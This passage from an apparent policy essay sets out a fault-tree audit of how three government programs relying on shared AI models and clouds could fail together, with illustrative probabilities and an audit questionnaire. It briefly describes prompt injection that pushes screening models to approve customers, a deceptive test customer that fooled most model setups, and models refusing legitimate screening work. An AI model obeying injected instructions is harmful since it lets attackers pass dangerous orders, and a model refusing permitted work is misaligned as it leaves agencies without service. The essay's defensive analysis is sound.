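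The question about developers matters because one decision can remove several of a company's models. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that complying meant disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic's other models stayed available. If M1 and M2 had been the two disabled models, the auditor would have had to add the order to the tree as a single cause of both failures.

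In the invented case, the danger comes from the base model. Acelas and colleagues warn that text on a web page or in a customer's order form can contain instructions that push a screening model toward approving the customer, an attack known as prompt injection. Wording that works on the base model might also work on M1 and M2. An attacker could then put the same wording into a report of a software flaw, a DNA order and a batch of fake posts.

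This inherited flaw, labeled L, belongs on all three programs' lists, which makes {L} a second cut set of order one. The first seven cut sets remain, but M1 and M2 now represent only each model's other failures, so that the auditor doesn't count the flaw twice.

### What the numbers add

Let each program's own failures have a probability of 0.05 on any occasion when the country needs it. Let each model fail with a probability of 0.02 and each cloud with a probability of 0.01, and let an attacker exploit L against all three programs with a probability of 0.005. Multiplying within each cut set and adding the results gives:

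| Cut sets | Probability |
|---|---|
| {C1} | 0.01 |
| {L} | 0.005 |
| {M1, *c*} | 0.001 |
| {M1, M2} | 0.0004 |
| The four sets of order three | 0.0002 |
| Total | about 0.0166 |

Adding the cut set probabilities slightly overstates the chance of joint failure because it counts cases where two cut sets occur together more than once. The exact figure is 0.0165. If the programs were independent but had the same individual failure rates, also estimated by simple addition, the probability that all three fail would be 0.085 × 0.095 × 0.085, or about 0.0007. Shared dependencies therefore make joint failure roughly 24 times as likely.

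Nobody measured these figures, so no agency should quote them. The useful result is the ordering of the cut sets by size. Two contain one event, two contain two, and the rest contain three. That ordering comes from the map and would be the same with any failure rates, but the ranking by probability could change with them. For example, if C1 failed on only 0.05% of occasions, {M1, *c*} would contribute more than {C1}, even though the failure of C1 alone would still stop everything.

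Rough numbers are also useful for comparing remedies:

| Change | Joint failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0166 |
| Halve *a*, *b* and *c* | 0.0159 |
| Give P2 a third model with the same ancestor | 0.0154 |
| Give P3 a model with a different ancestor | 0.0120 |
| Move P3 and its model to a third cloud | 0.0076 |

Each new model or cloud in the table is as reliable as the one it replaces. Giving P2 its own model, the obvious response to the supplier list, barely helps because P1 and P2 would still share C1 and L with P3.

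### A manual fallback for P3

The election office could instead train staff to look for fake networks by hand, though they couldn't replace everything that automated systems do. Meta told a UK parliamentary committee that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. But Meta's latest report on coordinated campaigns covers only six networks it disrupted in the first half of 2026. A small team might be able to investigate a few of the most suspicious networks before an election.

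Let F be the event that the fallback fails, with a probability of 0.1. The staff can take over if M2, C1 or L disables the automated system. They can't help with *c*, which includes problems such as a social media company cutting off the data that both the software and the staff need. P3's list becomes:

P3 = *c* + F(M2 + C1 + L)

The joint failure figure falls to about 0.0034, a fifth of its previous value, and no cut set of order one remains. C1 or L now causes joint failure only if the fallback also fails or P3 has one of its own faults.

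The fallback also makes reducing P3's own failure rate a more useful next step. Halving that rate would lower the joint figure by more than a quarter with the fallback in place, compared with less than 4% without it.

The staff must be able to work without C1. If they signed in through a service hosted there, {C1} would be a single cause again, and the joint figure would be about 0.012. The office can check this by blocking C1 for an afternoon and asking the staff to find a planted network.

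### The audit, step by step

1. **Define failure.** The auditor and each agency agree on what would count as failure and how soon it would cause harm.
2. **Trace the suppliers.** The auditor asks each contractor what its product needs, then asks the suppliers the same question, until the answers reach a model, a cloud region or a firm refusal.
3. **Give each item one name.** Company codes, model identifiers and file hashes help the auditor spot one supplier or model under two names.
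4. **Draw the tree.** An item goes under "or" unless somebody has shown that a substitute works.
5. **Find the cut sets.** A computer can do the algebra for a large tree, and the auditor looks first at the sets of order one.
6. **Screen what still looks separate.** Bills of materials, provenance tests and shared test cases can reveal common ancestors or mistakes. The auditor adds any new cause to the tree and repeats the algebra.
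7. **Turn things off.** Each agency blocks a shared item in a test copy of its program and records what stops. A surprise means that the tree is wrong.
8. **Compare remedies.** The auditor tries several sets of failure rates and favors a change that helps under most of them.
9. **Update the map.** Contractors report changes as they make them, and the auditor redraws the affected branches.

The questions for steps 1 to 4 fit on one page:

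| Who answers | Question |
|---|---|
| Agency | What would count as failure, and how soon would it cause harm? |
| Agency | Could staff do the work by hand? How much of it, and with which systems? |
| Agency | When did they last try? |
| Contractor | Which AI models and versions does the product use, including models inside other companies' services? |
| Contractor | Which other services does it need, such as web search, document reading or staff sign-in? |
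| Contractor | Which company hosts each item, and in which region? |
| Contractor | What does the product do if a model gives no answer? |
| Contractor | What is the substitute for each item, and when did you last test it on this task? |
| Contractor | Who could cut off your access, and with how much notice? |
| Model developer | Which earlier models and training data did you build on? |
| Model developer | Do all customers receive an update at once? |
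| Cloud company | Which services outside this region does it need in order to keep working or to restart? |
| Everyone | How did you check these answers, and what don't you know? |

The question about testing a substitute "on this task" can matter a great deal because a model may refuse the work. Acelas and colleagues left several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, out of their comparison because the models often refused to do the customer checks, citing biosecurity concerns. A health agency could have listed one of them as a backup and discovered the problem only when it needed the model.

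For step 6, the auditor may be able to reuse existing test cases. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested four language models on 384 real software flaws for which CISA's Vulnrichment project had already published ratings. The auditor could use such ratings as an answer key for P1, although developers may have trained newer models on them.

### Who has proposed something similar

No published audit seems to trace several defense programs to the AI models and clouds they depend on and then calculate how the programs could fail together. Some existing work covers parts of this analysis.

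prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, proposes that governments draw on several models for critical decisions, with stricter diversity rules for more critical uses and early pilots in cities or states. The essay's precedent is a US military policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two plants to be able to make critical electronics. But a rule like that needs a map to go with it. P1 and P3 already use models from different companies, so they would seem to comply while sharing both a cloud and an ancestor.

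A GAO team is assessing vulnerabilities across 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to GovCIO Media's *The Next AI Wave Requires Stronger Cyber Defenses, Data Management*. A separate GAO review examined how federal agencies buy AI, what difficulties they have and whether they are ready to share what they learn. Its three questions did not include whether different agencies had ended up with the same model.

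That question matters more as governments buy AI centrally. Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* warns that the US government's deals with Anthropic and OpenAI could make it reliant on them. After the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate how far models were built into their tools. This would be the second step of the audit, applied to a single company.

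A state could try the whole procedure on three of its own programs. It would need to question only a few contractors, and it would learn how many of them could answer.

### Objections to auditing

An attacker could use a finished map to identify C1 as a target. This is a serious objection, and keeping the map secret only partly answers it, because the map could leak. But some of the information is already public. On a call with reporters, an official identified Mythos as a Gold Eagle model, so an attacker could begin drawing the tree from press coverage. An election office that never asked its contractor about its dependencies would know less than that attacker about its own branch.

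Gold Eagle's list of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to attackers. The Record reports that its administrators are building a system to share the flaws without leaks. K&L Gates points out that the Carnegie Mellon institute behind VINCE has a legal form meant for holding sensitive data, which requires it to stay free of conflicts of interest and generally bars it from competing with private companies. A similar institute could hold the dependency map and give each agency only its own branch and the cut sets it can help to remove. A government that has no money to fix what it finds should probably not draw the map, because only attackers could benefit from it.

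Vendors may refuse to disclose their suppliers, some for good reasons such as confidentiality agreements or fear of lawsuits. K&L Gates advises companies to ask what legal protection they would have before they give Gold Eagle anything. The main law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies only under certain conditions. When Gold Eagle began, the law was due to expire on September 30, 2026. It also might not cover a list of the models in a product, which may not count as cyber-threat information.

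Gold Eagle relies on volunteers, but an agency can require disclosure in its contracts and let the contractor report to the institute instead of the agency. If a contractor still refuses, the auditor can apply the NRC's burden of proof by assuming that the contractor's product uses the same model and cloud as the others until the contractor documents otherwise.

A map can also become outdated within hours. If M1 became unavailable as suddenly as Anthropic's two models did, TriageCo and the screening service would look for a replacement that evening, and both might reasonably choose M2. All three programs would then depend on M2, and the joint failure figure without the manual fallback would rise from 0.0166 to about 0.035. The Record says the government relaxed its order weeks later, so a map updated once a year might never have shown the change.

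More frequent updates would help, but the auditor can also plan for the switch by including each program's intended substitute in the tree. The institute can then warn two contractors that have picked the same one. Slower changes matter too. Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST wants to adapt its National Vulnerability Database to AI-powered research. The auditor would then need to re-examine any triage program that draws on the database.

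The objection that unknown causes stay unknown is correct. Acelas and colleagues tested their five models in ten setups, with and without specialized tools, on a made-up customer from "PathoSense Labs." The customer's web address ended in .org, while a real Belgian company called PathoSense used .com. The fake customer fooled the models in eight of the ten setups, mostly because they found accurate information about the real company and used it to clear the fake one.

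A supplier list for those ten setups would have shown five developers and a single search service, Tavily, used by all ten. The shared service might have made an auditor suspicious, but the test did not establish that Tavily was to blame. Somebody found the weakness by inventing a deceptive customer. Audits therefore need adversarial tests as well as questionnaires, and their joint failure figures are best read as minimums. If an overlooked cause had a 0.002 probability of disabling all three programs and the manual fallback, the joint failure figure would rise from 0.0034 to 0.0054.

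Finally, sharing one very good model may beat using several weaker ones. Leave clouds and ancestry aside, and compare an excellent shared model that fails 0.5% of the time with three unrelated models that each fail 4% of the time. The programs' own failure rates stay at 5%:

| | One excellent shared model | Three weaker, unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Each program fails | 5.5% | 9% |
| All three fail together | 0.5% | 0.07% |

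The weaker models make joint failure about seven times less likely, but they cause many more ordinary failures. They are justified only if the harm from a joint failure exceeds that of three separate failures by at least a little over 20 times the harm of one program failing alone. A simultaneous cyberattack, outbreak and disinformation campaign might be that bad, but someone who thinks such a combination very unlikely could reasonably prefer the shared model.

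The choice is easier when the alternatives are nearly as good. In the customer checks, the ten setups passed between 83.7% and 89.8% of the tests. The best and worst both used Gemini 2.5 Pro and differed only in their tools. For that task, P2 could probably change models without losing much accuracy, provided the new model didn't refuse it.
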